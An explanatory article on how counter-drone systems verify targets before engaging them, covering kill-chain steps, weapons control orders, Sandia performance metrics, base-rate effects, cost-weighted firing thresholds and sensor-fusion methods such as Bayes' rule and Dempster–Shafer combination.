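# How counter-drone systems check a target before firing, and how those checks are tested

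## The steps from a sensor alarm to a shot

A counter-drone system combines sensors, software and weapons to find small unmanned aircraft near a protected place and, where necessary, stop them. Armies set up these systems around bases and moving units, and security agencies use them at sites such as airports and large public events. Official documents usually call the aircraft, its controller and the link between them an unmanned aircraft system (UAS), and call the defence counter-UAS or C-UAS. The device that acts on the drone, called the effector, can be a jammer, gun, missile, net, interceptor drone or laser.

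A sensor alarm alone does not justify a shot, so the crew and its software work through a series of steps before firing. Military writers call these steps a kill chain or engagement chain. Most of the steps include a check by software or a person, called a verification layer, that can stop the process. These layers guard against wrongful engagement, which means firing on something that is not a legitimate target, such as a bird, a friendly drone or a light aircraft with people in it. But checking takes time, and a crew that checks for too long may let a real attacker through.

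Suppose a quadcopter, a small battery-powered drone with four rotors, is flying toward a fuel depot guarded by a military unit. So far, the unit's crew sees only a new mark on a radar screen. To get from that mark to a justified shot, the crew must detect the object, track it, classify it, identify it, decide what to do about it, engage it and assess the result. Other published versions divide the work differently, but these seven steps separate some questions that shorter versions combine.

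### Detection and tracking

A detection means only that something may be in the air and deserves a closer look. *Counter-UAS Operations*, a two-page public guide from the US Department of Defense, lists four kinds of sensor: radar, radio-frequency receivers, cameras (ordinary and infrared) and microphones.

Radar sends out radio waves and measures their reflections, which gives an object's position, speed and approximate size. Small drones reflect little of the signal. *Counter Unmanned Aerial System Decision-Aid Logic Process (C-UAS DALP)* (Bullard, Ferrell and colleagues, 2018), a project at the US Naval Postgraduate School, cites trials in which one portable radar picked up a DJI Phantom, a common consumer quadcopter, at about 1.1 miles and a two-seat Cessna at about 4 miles. Small drones are also often slow, and traditional air-defence radars filter out slow-moving returns. *Protecting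 the Force from Uncrewed Aerial Systems* (Watling and Bronk, 2024), a study for the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that when a crew opens that filter wide enough to admit drones, false returns clutter the display and the crew's workload climbs steeply.

A radio-frequency receiver detects the signals that pass between a drone and its operator and compares them with a library of known signatures, without transmitting anything itself. With several antennas, it can also locate the drone and sometimes its operator. It cannot detect a drone that is not transmitting, so the absence of a signal does not prove that no drone is present.

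Cameras can show an object's silhouette and, on a quadcopter, usually the load slung underneath. They need a clear line of sight, and fog, rain and dust quickly degrade their images. Bullard and colleagues estimate that at several miles the whole drone may cover only five to eight pixels. Thermal imagers detect heat, so they work in the dark, but an electric drone gives off much less heat than one with a combustion engine. The imagers' range varies widely by instrument. The same project collected figures in which one imager could track a particular small drone at about 0.3 miles and another at about 2.2 miles.

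Microphones pick up the sound of motors and rotors. They are cheap and can help identify the type of drone, but a single microphone gives only a direction, and the useful range is in the hundreds of yards. The US Army's counter-drone manual, *ATP 3-01.81* (2023), states that no one type of sensor is fully effective and recommends a network of several.

Many alarms have nothing to do with drones. These are called nuisance alarms if the crew traces them to a harmless cause, such as a bird or the weather, and false alarms if nobody can find a cause. Test reports often pool the two as "false positives", but the distinction is useful because engineers can work on a known cause and can do much less about an unknown one.

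The next step is tracking, when the crew needs to know whether successive detections belong to one real object and where that object is going. The US Army uses "location" for where the object was at one moment and "track" for a compilation of locations over time. A patch of clutter that flickers once or twice will not normally form a steady track, so some alarms are ruled out at this step. Displays vary in how much they show the crew. One may show only a warning for a quadrant of the sky, while another may show a circle that marks the estimated position and its likely error. Makers can fairly call both tracking.

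Aiming a weapon requires a far more precise track than raising a warning does. Microphones and most radio-frequency receivers cannot supply what Watling and Bronk call a weapons-grade track, so the crew uses the bearing from these sensors to point a more precise one at the object, typically a camera with a laser rangefinder or a fire-control radar. At the depot, a receiver might give the first warning and a camera might supply the track for a gun.

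### Classification and identification

Classification means deciding what kind of object the track represents, such as a drone, bird, balloon or crewed aircraft. The exact type of a crewed military aircraft is also a fair guide to its mission. Watling and Bronk argue that type is a much less reliable guide for drones, because many airframes look alike and a drone's task depends on what it carries. They propose that crews compare flight path, silhouette, radio emissions and sound, which often requires readings from two or three sensors.

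An error at this step can do harm before anyone checks whose drone it is. During a large American field exercise in March 2024, Watling and Bronk saw a counter-drone system classify all the personal radios of friendly troops in its area as drones and promptly shut down the squadron's communications. A better list of friendly drones would not have helped, because the objects were not aircraft.

Suppose the depot's crew has correctly labeled a track "quadcopter". The crew then has to identify the drone, which means deciding whose it is and whether it is friendly, neutral or hostile. The label is not enough to decide this because, as the US Army points out, both sides may fly the same model. The manual distinguishes two methods. Positive identification relies on the object itself, using methods such as visual recognition or identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded radio query that friendly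 aircraft answer. Procedural identification relies on where, when, how high and on what heading the object flies. If the unit's airspace plan shows no friendly flight near the depot at that hour, the crew has procedural evidence that the drone is not friendly, but that evidence is only as reliable as the plan. The Army prefers positive identification but expects units to use a mix of both.

The best available identification will often be "unknown". What the crew may do with an unknown drone depends on an order it received before the alarm.

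### The decision and the weapons control orders

Weapons control orders set, in advance, the conditions under which a crew may fire. In the US Army's definitions there are three:

- **Weapons hold:** the crew may fire only in self-defence or when a proper higher authority orders it.
- **Weapons tight:** the crew may fire only on drones that it has identified as hostile under the rules of engagement, the standing orders on the use of force.
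- **Weapons free:** the crew may fire on any drone that it has not positively identified as friendly.

The Army issued a new edition of the manual in May 2025, according to Soldier Systems' *US Army Publishes ATP 3-01.81, Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System (C-UAS) Operations* (2025). The National Academies' *Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System (CUAS) Capability for Battalion-and-Below Operations* (2018), an American scientific review, gives the three definitions in almost the same words as the 2023 text, so they had been stable at least up to that text.

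When a crew has no evidence that a quadcopter's owner is friendly or hostile, it may fire on the drone under weapons free but not under weapons tight. Under weapons hold, the crew may not fire even with firm proof that the drone is hostile, unless the drone is attacking or the crew receives an order to fire.

The weapons control order in force determines what evidence is needed before firing. Under weapons tight, somebody must show that a drone is hostile, so missing evidence protects it. Under weapons free, a drone is protected only if somebody shows that it is friendly, so a friendly drone that fails to identify itself may be shot at. A single error rate for identification therefore gives little idea of how many wrongful engagements to expect unless the test results also state the control order.

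Even under weapons free, a counter-drone crew must classify a target before firing, because the order as written for these units permits fire only on drones. Commanders can also set different orders for different kinds of aircraft. If weapons free applies to drones and weapons tight to helicopters, a crew that mistakes a helicopter for a drone will also apply the looser rule to it.

Once the order is known, the decision is whether there is a need to engage and, if so, by what method, according to the US Army. Whoever holds engagement authority, the power to order or permit a shot, makes that decision. Firing is only one possible outcome. Bullard and colleagues designed the logic for a software aid that recommends attacking, continuing to monitor or dropping the track. If the quadcopter turns away from the depot, continuing to monitor it or dropping the track may well be right.

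### Engagement and assessment

The choice of method depends on what each effector does to the drone. A jammer drowns out the drone's radio link or satellite-navigation signal, and a spoofer feeds the drone a false position. Guns and missiles break the drone up. A net fired from the ground or from another drone allows a controlled descent but has a short range. Lasers are accurate and have a longer range, but they need a clear line of sight. They dazzle a camera at low power and destroy components at high power. High-power microwaves damage unprotected electronics. Kinetic action means a physically destructive engagement, and here it includes destructive lasers because they require the same checks as guns.

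Kinetic action needs stronger proof than jamming, mainly because it cannot be undone if the target turns out to be, for example, a light aircraft. A crew that finds it is jamming a friendly drone can switch the jammer off, and the drone may have flown itself home in the meantime. Shooting at a drone also sends wreckage, whatever the drone was carrying and every missed round to the ground. With small arms, many rounds will miss, because the US Army's technique is volume fire, in which a whole unit fills the air ahead of the drone with bullets. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Small Drones, Big Problems* (2026) reports that a 2026 handbook from Joint Interagency Task Force 401 (JIATF 401), an American counter-drone body, treats kinetic defeat as the last resort and the option with the greatest risk of collateral damage.

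The difference is one of degree, though, because jamming can also make a drone crash, as the US Army warns, and can hurt the side that uses it. Watling and Bronk report that on one operation in March 2024, electronic protection against drones knocked out the system that shows friendly positions across a whole division's front, and troops had to navigate by map for a long period. That was serious but recoverable. A lower standard of proof for jamming seems reasonable on this evidence, provided the crew still checks what else the jammer will affect.

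The site also affects which weapon the crew uses and when. Bullard and colleagues reserve kinetic weapons and lasers for places where the drone can acceptably crash near the point of engagement. A fuel depot is a poor place to use either once the quadcopter is overhead, so the crew may have good reason to act while the drone is still over open ground, or to choose a net.

After engaging a target, the crew needs to assess whether the threat is over. In *Defensive Counter-Air Operations*, written for a NATO-accredited air power centre, Schmidt and Pronk (2021) list three possible results of this assessment: an all-clear, a second engagement or a warning to the sites under threat. The US Army keeps other sensors and weapons following the target during the shot in case it misses. The crew should recheck the track before a second shot, because it may by then be following debris. On the ground,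 disposal specialists make the wreck safe before anyone examines it. That examination can provide the first solid evidence of whether the crew fired on the right object.

### Differences between published chains

Janssens and Middeldorp (2026) observe in *Probability Hacking and the Design of Trustworthy ML for Signal Processing* that nations and institutions have each developed their own definition of the chain. The definitions differ in their labels and in where they place the question of whose drone it is.

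| Source | Steps | Where the question "whose is it?" falls |
|---|---|---|
| US Army | detect (including track), identify, decide, defeat | identify |
| National Academies | detect, classify, recognize, identify, friend-or-foe assessment | friend-or-foe assessment |
| Schmidt and Pronk | find, fix, track, target, engage, assess | fix, with a second check under target |
| Bullard and colleagues | detect, characterize, act | characterize |
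| Watling and Bronk | detection, classification, discrimination, distribution and cueing, then engagement | discrimination |
| Janssens and Middeldorp | prevention, detection, tracking, classification and identification, designation of intent, engagement, forensics | no separate step; designation of intent comes nearest |

"Identify" means different things to different organizations. The National Academies use it to mean naming a drone's make and model, and their definitions state that this does not confirm allegiance. The US Army uses it to mean establishing whether a drone is friendly or hostile, although the same manual also calls for the make and model where possible. A supplier who reports that a system "identifies" nine drones in ten may mean only that it names the model. The vocabulary was still unsettled in 2026, when JIATF 401 issued a pocket guide partly to establish common terms,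 according to Unmanned Airspace's *US task force publishes counter-UAS tactical reference guide* (2026).

### Verification and validation

"Verify" is also ambiguous. In engineering, verification means checking that a system meets its written specification. In operations, it means checking that a target is what it seems and that the shot is permissible. Bullard and colleagues use the word both ways, for testing their simulation model and for the operator's final check of the rules of engagement and the risk of collateral damage. In the term "verification layer", the word has the operational sense. Validation means finding out whether the system does its job in the conditions it will actually meet. In March 2026, JIATF 401 released standard guidelines for testing counter-drone equipment, and it later published the full unclassified text, according to the Department of War's *JIATF 401 Publishes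 Testing and Evaluation Criteria* (2026).

A system can meet its specification and still fail validation. Janssens and Middeldorp illustrate this with two invented cases, which show how such a failure could happen but not how often it does. In the first, a start-up wins a public tender with the best test scores for a neural network that finds small drones in cluttered radar data. It has trained and validated the network only on fixed-wing drones and does not make this clear. At a city event, attackers send a rotary-wing drone, and the system misses it. The start-up had not falsified its scores, but the buyer wrongly assumed that they applied to all types of drone.

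In the second case, an army specifies at least 85% accuracy. The manufacturer delivers a network that meets the figure but, citing trade secrets, refuses to reveal how it was developed. All the training data came from clear skies and dry ground, and an employee had adjusted the data to reach 85%. During a hailstorm the radar triggers too early, the commander fires too soon, there is no time to reload, and the base is lost. An independent check against the specification might have exposed the doctored figure, but it would not have revealed the weakness in hail unless the specification mentioned bad weather.

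Janssens and Middeldorp propose that developers register their research design in advance, including the choice of data and the errors it may contain. With registration, the first buyer could have seen that rotary-wing drones were missing, but the second would still have needed a trial in bad weather to learn how the radar behaves in hail.

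## Setting the time available and the errors that can be tolerated

An evaluator judging the checks at the fuel depot needs figures for how quickly and how accurately they must work. Those figures depend on what could be lost at the site, which drones the crew expects and what the crew may legally do. Test results that are good enough for one site can therefore be too poor for another.

*Counter-Unmanned Aircraft Systems (CUAS) Security Performance Metrics and Requirements* (2020), a slide presentation from Sandia National Laboratories, gives a method for setting the time available and the errors that can be tolerated. Sandia is an American nuclear weapons laboratory that also designs security for nuclear materials. The site's managers must first say what they are protecting, how big and fast the expected drones are, and what those drones might carry. They must also say when policy allows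 the crew to stop a drone, and what legal liability and what loss of life, material or mission they will accept. The evaluator then turns this information into distances, times and error rates.

### Sandia's measures

Russell, Kouhestani and colleagues (2020), in *Development Of Metrics And Requirements To Enable Down-selection And Evaluation*, describe detection as the most common and most misunderstood measure of a security system. In their usage, a sensor that raises an alarm has not yet detected anything, because the system or its operator must still work out what caused the alarm. They call that second step assessment, and they define the probability of detection as a product:

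P_D = P_S × P_A

P_S is the probability that the sensor raises an alarm when a drone is present. P_A is the probability that the system or its operator then correctly identifies the cause. If a radar senses 90% of drones and the crew correctly identifies the cause of 80% of the resulting alarms, the overall probability of detection, P_D, is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. A supplier who advertises 90% detection may be quoting P_S alone.

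Other sources multiply different factors. *Security Technology Testing and Evaluation Manual* (Aragon, Baum and colleagues, 2021), also from Sandia, adds a factor for the probability that the alarm reaches the person who must assess it. *System Analysis of Counter-Unmanned Aerial Systems Kill Chain in an Operational Environment* (Tan, Van Bossuyt and Hale, 2021) multiplies factors for sensing, tracking and data transmission, with no separate factor for assessment. An evaluator comparing two of these figures has to check which factors each one includes. The factors within a figure must also describe the same conditions, because multiplying a P_S from a clear day by a P_A from a foggy one does not give a useful result.

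Assessment time runs from the alarm until its cause is correctly identified. Russell and colleagues also count tracking drops, when the system loses track of the drone. They count drops separately before assessment, between assessment and neutralization (stopping the drone or turning it away), and during neutralization. A drop just before a shot is more serious than one just after the alarm because the crew has less time to find the object again and confirm that it is the same one. To measure tracking accuracy, testers compare the system's reported positions with those from a GPS tracker on the drone.

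The last two measures are the numbers of nuisance alarms and false alarms per day, which testers count while they are not flying drones. Aragon and colleagues, writing about security sensors in general, give typical limits for an outdoor sensor of three nuisance alarms and one false alarm per day, averaged over 30 days. A radar that searches several kilometres of sky will detect far more birds than a sensor on a fence, so a counter-drone site may need to set its own limits. It should set them carefully, because operators who receive too many alarms begin to disregard them.

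A more sensitive setting also causes more nuisance alarms, so Aragon and colleagues advise testers to fix the sensor's settings once it has passed its detection tests, and to collect the nuisance alarms with those same settings. Otherwise a product could pass the detection test at high sensitivity and the nuisance alarm test at low sensitivity, without meeting both requirements at the same setting.

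### Working backward from the protected site

To find out how much time the checks may take, Russell and colleagues start from the point where the crew must have stopped the drone and work outward. Their example is a Group 2 drone, an American military category for aircraft of 21 to 55 pounds, carrying explosives toward people. They assume a top speed of 290 mph (about 130 metres per second), a payload of 55 pounds and a necessary distance of 1,850 feet (about 564 metres) between the explosive and the people. The rest is simple arithmetic:

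sensing distance = stopping distance + speed × total time for all steps

Suppose sensing, assessing, deciding and neutralizing take a total of 30 seconds, a figure assumed here and not taken from Sandia. The drone covers 3.9 km in that time, so the system must sense it about 4.5 km away. Every further 10 seconds of checking adds 1.3 km to that distance. If the shot fails at the 564-metre line, the drone can reach the people about four seconds later, so the 30 seconds must also include time for any second attempt.

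These inputs are severe, perhaps deliberately. The speed is roughly the category's 250-knot ceiling. In the version of the categories that Tan and colleagues reproduce, 55 pounds is the maximum takeoff weight of the whole aircraft, so no Group 2 drone could carry that much explosive. The distance corresponds to the 1,850 feet listed as the preferred distance from a 50-pound suitcase bomb in CISA's *Bomb Threat Stand-Off Card* (2025), a US government guide to evacuation. The mandatory distance for the same bomb is only 150 feet (46 metres). Under the card's guidance, people between those distances should move farther away or, if they cannot, shelter indoors away from windows and outside walls.

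For comparison, Tan and colleagues expect hobby drones at their hypothetical airport to fly at about 68 km/h, or 19 metres per second. The table gives the sensing distance at both speeds for each of CISA's two distances.

| Drone speed | Stopping distance | 20 seconds for all steps | 30 seconds | 40 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 m/s | 564 m | 3.2 km | 4.5 km | 5.8 km |
| 130 m/s | 46 m | 2.6 km | 3.9 km | 5.2 km |
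| 19 m/s | 564 m | 0.9 km | 1.1 km | 1.3 km |
| 19 m/s | 46 m | 0.4 km | 0.6 km | 0.8 km |

The evaluator can also reverse the calculation and work out the time available from a measured sensor range. The portable radar that picked up a DJI Phantom at 1.1 miles would give a crew about a minute to stop a 19 m/s drone before it reached the 564-metre line. If the drone flew at 130 m/s and was detected at the same distance, the crew would have nine seconds.

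Both versions assume the drone flies straight in at constant speed. They measure distance from whatever the site is protecting, whereas Sandia's testers record positions relative to the counter-drone equipment. If the depot's radar stands 500 metres behind the fuel tanks, as seen from the approaching drone, the crew has 500 metres less in which to stop the drone than the distances in the test report imply.

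A system's overall probability of success may not show whether it can act in time. In a hypothetical example in its slides, Sandia National Laboratories gives a system a 0.9 probability of sensing a drone at 1,000 metres, 0.8 of assessing it at 500 metres and 0.9 of neutralizing it at 300 metres, in 60 seconds. Sandia multiplies these to get an overall probability of about 60% and asks whether that is good enough. It would not be for most drones, because the system is too slow. If neutralization begins at 500 metres and ends 60 seconds later at 300 metres, the drone can be moving at no more than 3.3 metres per second. A hobby drone would cover 1.1 km in that time. A requirement should therefore specify a range, a time and a drone speed for every probability.

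It should also state how many drones may arrive together. In an earlier version of the slides *CUAS Security Performance Metrics and Requirements*, Russell (2019) notes that the example system can handle only one drone every 60 seconds.

Tan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about time by simulating an airport. The probability of a kill fell steeply if processing, responding or neutralizing took more than 10 seconds, and the range of first detection and the response time had the largest effects. Their data were fictitious, so the 10-second figure should not be used as a requirement, but the backward calculation gives good reason to expect the same pattern at real sites.

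### What to do when the time is too short

If the checks take longer than the time available, the site's operators can buy better sensors, speed up the checks, delegate the decision earlier or protect a smaller area, but each option has drawbacks.

A longer-range sensor gives a crew more time to make the same checks, if hills and buildings do not block its view. A crew that tries to extend its range by making its existing sensor more sensitive will get more nuisance alarms, each of which takes time to assess.

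Tan and colleagues recommend software that sorts the alarms and regular practice, either of which may make checks faster. But if a camera has to classify a drone sooner, the drone will be farther away and smaller in the image. The evaluator can calculate how close the drone can get before an answer comes too late. If neutralizing takes an assumed 10 seconds and the stopping distance is 564 metres, the decision must come by about 1.9 km for the 130 m/s drone and about 750 metres for the hobby drone, so a classifier's accuracy at 300 metres is irrelevant to either decision.

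A senior officer can delegate the decision in advance by setting what evidence is sufficient and who may act on it, so the crew does not have to wait for the officer after an alarm. How much time this saves depends on the site's legal powers. If the crew may act only after a drone crosses the fence, detecting it 4 km out gives them more time to check it but no more time to engage it.

A smaller protected area helps more against a slow drone than a fast one. Suppose the depot moves its staff into a solid building and decides it can accept an explosion 46 metres away instead of 564. Against the hobby drone, this nearly halves the sensing distance needed for a 30-second process, from 1.1 km to 0.6 km. Against the 130 m/s drone, it shortens the 4.5 km sensing distance by only half a kilometre, or four seconds of checking. CISA's distances are for people, so the depot would need a separate calculation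 for fuel tanks, which cannot be moved indoors.

### Why most flagged tracks can be harmless

P_D measures how well a system finds drones when they are present. It does not give the proportion of alarms that justify firing, because that also depends on how much harmless traffic the system picks up. Sandia's assessment step determines only whether a drone caused the alarm, and that drone may well belong to a photographer or to the depot's own guards.

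In an invented example, a site records 100,000 harmless tracks and 100 hostile ones over a long period. A check correctly flags 99% of the hostile tracks as hostile and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, which gives 99 correct flags and 1,000 false ones. Only 9% of the flagged tracks are hostile, so a crew that fired on every flag would be wrong about ten times for each time it was right.

People who overlook this effect commit the base-rate fallacy. They judge a result by the accuracy of the test and forget how rare the condition is. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, examined the same problem in software that detects break-ins on computer networks. He assumed a million log entries a day, of which 20 came from intruders. Even with perfect detection and only one wrong alarm per 100,000 harmless entries, a third of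 the alarms would be wrong. He concluded that the false alarm rate, not the detection rate, limits what such a system can do.

The same is true of the invented drone check. If it caught every hostile track instead of 99%, the chance that a flagged track was hostile would still be only 9%. Wrongly flagging 0.1% of harmless tracks instead of 1% would raise that chance to about 50%, and reducing the rate to 0.01% would raise it to about 91%. A second check can also raise it, as long as it does not make the same mistakes as the first.

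The check is much more reliable when it clears a track than when it flags one. Of the 99,001 tracks it leaves unflagged, only one is hostile. A site could reasonably use it to decide which tracks need no further attention, but require much more evidence before firing.

The mix of tracks in a trial can easily hide the problem. If half of them are hostile, about 99% of the same check's flags will be correct, and a buyer may expect the same at the depot. Overall accuracy can also mislead. With 1,000 harmless tracks per hostile one, a useless program that called everything harmless would be right 99.9% of the time, compared with 99% for the real check. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) make this point about medical software in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, where they say that comparing accuracy figures from groups with different rates of a disease is generally meaningless.

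A model's reported confidence needs correcting when the proportion of hostile tracks at a site differs from that in the trial. Suppose a model is 90% confident that a track is hostile, and that this figure was right in a trial where half the tracks were hostile. The odds that the track was hostile were 9 to 1. At a site with 1,000 harmless tracks per hostile one, they fall to 9 to 1,000, a probability of about 0.9%. The correction assumes that hostile and harmless tracks look the same in both places and that only their proportions differ. If the trial used different drones or had no birds, the evaluator needs new data.

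Patriot, the American air-defence missile system, provides a real example, though with missiles and crewed aircraft instead of small drones. According to a task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, Patriot units in the 2003 Iraq war engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles in 30 days, during which coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The units also fired on coalition aircraft in two incidents, killing three crew members. That is only about one wrongful engagement per 20,000 friendly sorties, but it is also two out of eleven engagements, or 18%. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory reports the same percentage and calls it unacceptable. The task force pointed out that Patriot may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even very unlikely failures could kill.

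An evaluator can turn a tolerable number of wrongful engagements into a required error rate. Suppose the depot sees 1,000 harmless tracks a week and its managers will accept one wrongful engagement in ten years (again, invented figures). About 520,000 harmless tracks will appear over those ten years, so the verification layers together may let through no more than one in 520,000. If one check lets through one in 100, the others together may let through only one in 5,200 of the tracks that remain. Showing that a system meets this limit through live trials alone would take an impractical number of flights.

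### Weighing a missed attack against a wrongful engagement

A crew can avoid every wrongful engagement by never firing, and can avoid missing an attack by firing at everything. Where it should stand between the two depends on the cost of each error. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives the standard rule for choosing a threshold. Applied to a shot, it is:

fire only if the probability that the target is hostile exceeds C_W / (C_W + C_M)

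C_W is the loss from a wrongful engagement and C_M the loss from a missed attack. If the two are equal, the threshold is 50%. The values below are invented and show only how far the threshold can move.

| Situation | Cost of a miss : cost of a wrongful engagement | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| War zone, only small uncrewed drones in the area | 20 : 1 | 5% |
| Airport, gun or missile | 1 : 100 | 99% |
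| City crowd, gun | 1 : 10 | 91% |
| City crowd, radio takeover of the drone | 20 : 1 | 5% |

At a forward position in a war zone, a missed drone may kill soldiers, while a mistaken shot may destroy one of the army's own quadcopters. Under the first row, the 9% chance from the invented check would justify a shot. But using that row means accepting up to 20 wrongful engagements for every attack stopped, and managers should see that ratio before they agree to it. The rule also cannot override the law or the rules of engagement. Under weapons tight, a 9% chance that a drone is hostile does not amount to identifying it as hostile. The row no longer applies once crewed friendly aircraft enter the area, as the Patriot incidents show.

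At an airport, the object might be a passenger aircraft. Tan and colleagues cite Flight PS752, an airliner that an air-defence unit near Tehran shot down after misidentifying it. Missing a drone can also be catastrophic if it hits an airliner, but an airport can reduce that risk by stopping its flights, an option that a forward position usually lacks. Stopping flights is expensive, as the drone sightings at Gatwick in 2018 and at Changi in Singapore in 2019 showed, but it doesn't kill anyone. An airport can therefore sensibly set a low threshold for closing a runway and a very high one for firing.

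Over a city, even a correct shot can hurt people. Tan and colleagues use an earlier estimate of a 2–6% chance that a small drone brought down by a defender causes injury or damage. That risk will be higher over a full stadium than over an empty field. It also changes the calculation, because even a successful shot leaves some expected harm. The general form of the rule in Flores and colleagues accounts for this by comparing the results of acting and not acting, for both hostile and harmless targets.

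The 2026 football World Cup gives some idea of how rare attacks are among drones over cities. Police1's *FBI agents seized more than 700 illegal drones during World Cup* (2026) reports that the FBI had detected nearly 1,600 illegal drones around the 11 American venues by 15 July, and that its director reported no major security incidents. Since these were real drones, even a perfect test for telling drones from birds would have flagged them all. But a missed attack was still a real danger. Gulf News' *More than 1,000 drones detected since start of World Cup* (2026) reports that in June the FBI said it had foiled a plot that apparently involved launching explosive drones near an event at the White House.

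American authorities dealt with this partly by choosing effectors that make a mistake less harmful. By the halfway point of the World Cup they had neutralized more than 300 drones, all without force, according to the White House official in charge. FedScoop's *FBI, DHS emphasize no-drone zones as World Cup kicks off* (2026) describes two of the products agencies had bought: a drone that fires nets, and a system that takes over an intruding drone's controls and lands it. If a harmless hobby drone is landed by mistake, its owner loses some flying time and perhaps the drone, whereas a mistaken shot over a crowd could do far more harm. A city therefore needs a separate threshold for each effector, and a test report that gives only one error rate should state which effector and threshold that rate applies to.

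## Confirming that the object is a drone

The rule for weighing a missed attack against a wrongful engagement uses the probability that the target is hostile. The depot's crew cannot estimate that probability sensibly until it knows whether the object is a drone or something else, such as a gull, a balloon or a light aircraft. One sensor is rarely enough to identify the object, so sites combine several. Evaluators have to test both the combination and the recognition models, the software that labels what each sensor detects.

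### Matching detections to one object

Before a camera can confirm a radar track, the software must establish that both sensors are observing the same object. The usual tool is a Kalman filter, which predicts where the object should be at the next measurement and then corrects the prediction:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

When a sensor measures position directly, the gain K lies between 0 and 1. If the prediction and the measurement are equally uncertain, K is 0.5 and the new estimate falls halfway between them. A detection close enough to the prediction joins the track, and one too far away may start a new track.

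Filtering greatly reduces the error from noisy sensors. *EchoHawk* (Shulman, 2026) describes an open-source system that finds drones by sound. In a simulation, a tracker that filters its measurements cut the error in the drone's bearing from about 5.7 degrees to 1.9. At 300 metres, that reduces the sideways error from about 30 metres to 10, but the tracker could still confuse the drone with a gull flying within 10 metres of it.

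A matching error can make two sensors seem to agree when each has correctly detected a different object. Suppose the depot's radar is following a gull, and the camera turns toward it but finds a quadcopter farther away on the same bearing. The software may then attach the label "drone" to the gull's position. Late data can have a similar effect. If the camera's clock is one second out, a hobby drone flying at 19 metres per second appears 19 metres from its radar position, and a drone flying at 130 metres per second appears 130 metres away. A test with a lone drone in an empty sky will not reveal these mismatches, so testers should fly drones near birds and near each other, and count how often a label is attached to the wrong track.

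Cueing is the use of one sensor to direct another. Typically, a radar finds the object and turns a camera toward it. *Standardized Evaluation of Counter-Drone Systems* (2025), from the EU-funded COURAGEOUS project, notes that ordinary cameras are very often used as a secondary sensor, to help identify the object or give operators a picture of it.

Cueing affects how an evaluator should interpret the camera's test results. A camera pointed only where the radar reports a target cannot detect drones the radar missed, so it cannot raise the detection rate. The birds it records are also unusual, because they are the ones the radar has already misclassified as drones. A model that rejects 99% of ordinary birds may reject a much smaller share of these.

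### Combining evidence by Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the probability that an object is a drone after a sensor has flagged it:

P(drone | flag) = P(flag | drone) × P(drone) / [P(flag | drone) × P(drone) + P(flag | not drone) × P(not drone)]

With several sensors it is easier to use odds. If the sensors' errors are independent, the crew can multiply:

odds after both flags = odds before × (radar's hit rate / radar's false-flag rate) × (camera's hit rate / camera's false-flag rate)

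The invented site in the base-rate example recorded 100,000 harmless tracks and 100 hostile ones. Suppose that all the harmless tracks are birds, balloons and clutter, and that every drone is hostile. The radar check flags 99% of the drones and 1% of everything else. Before any check, the odds that a track is a drone are 1 to 1,000. A radar flag multiplies those odds by 99, which gives the 9% chance calculated earlier. A flag from a camera check with the same error rates multiplies them by 99 again, to about 9.8 to 1, or a 91% chance that the object is a drone.

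The radar passes 99 drone tracks and 1,000 tracks of harmless objects to the camera. The camera then flags 98 of the drone tracks and 10 of the others.

This result depends heavily on the radar and camera making errors independently. A distant gull may give a radar return like a small drone's and appear on camera as a few dark pixels, so both sensors can misclassify it. If the camera also misclassifies half the harmless objects that the radar misclassifies, 500 of those objects remain flagged and only about 16% of the flagged tracks are drones.

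| Share of the radar's false flags that the camera repeats | Harmless tracks still flagged | Chance that a flagged track is a drone |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 10 | 91% |
| 10% | 100 | about 50% |
| 50% | 500 | 16% |
| 100% | 1,000 | 9% |

A supplier who multiplies two error rates from separate tests is assuming the top row. To find out which row applies, the evaluator should collect harmless tracks that the radar wrongly flagged and run the camera check on them. A test with 1,000 of these tracks would easily show whether the camera check repeats 10 of the radar's errors or 500.

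### Dempster–Shafer combination

Bayes' rule needs a starting probability, which a new site may not have. Dempster–Shafer theory lets each sensor leave part of its belief unassigned, as a measure of ignorance. For each sensor, the beliefs in the possible classes (b) and the unassigned part (u) add up to 1. Dempster's rule combines sensors 1 and 2 as follows, for each class k:

b_k = {[b_k(1) + u(1)] × [b_k(2) + u(2)] − u(1) × u(2)} / (1 − C)

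u = u(1) × u(2) / (1 − C)

C is the conflict between the sensors. The software calculates it by multiplying each belief from one sensor by each of the other sensor's beliefs in a different class, then adding the products.

Suppose the radar software assigns 0.6 to "drone" and 0.1 to "bird" and leaves 0.3 unassigned, while the camera software assigns 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The conflict between them is 0.11. Combining them gives 0.78 for "drone" and 0.09 for "bird", with 0.13 unassigned. Because the two results agree, the combined belief in "drone" is higher than either sensor's alone, which is reasonable only if the results were produced independently. *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection* (Golovchits, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) treats that assumption as roughly sound for video, sound and radio signals, and weaker for colour and thermal cameras watching the same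 scene.

The rule also handles strong disagreement badly. If the radar assigns 0.9 to "drone", the camera assigns 0.9 to "bird" and each leaves 0.1 unassigned, the rule gives each class a combined belief of 0.47 and reduces the unassigned part to 0.05. Software that checked only the unassigned part would treat this contradiction as a well-supported result.

*Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation* (Suttorp, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) rejects Dempster's rule for paired cameras because the cameras are not independent sources. Its method first converts any conflict between the cameras into uncertainty, then combines their outputs with an averaging rule. In the contradictory example, this would leave about 83% of the belief unassigned, which is much closer to what a crew should conclude.

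The experiment could not show whether the conflict adjustment helps in practice. It used 318 paired colour and thermal recordings in which a drone was almost always present. Results from the two cameras rarely conflicted, so the adjustment changed nothing. To test how a system handles disagreement between sensors, a benchmark needs many scenes without drones, as well as scenes that cause errors in one sensor but not the other.

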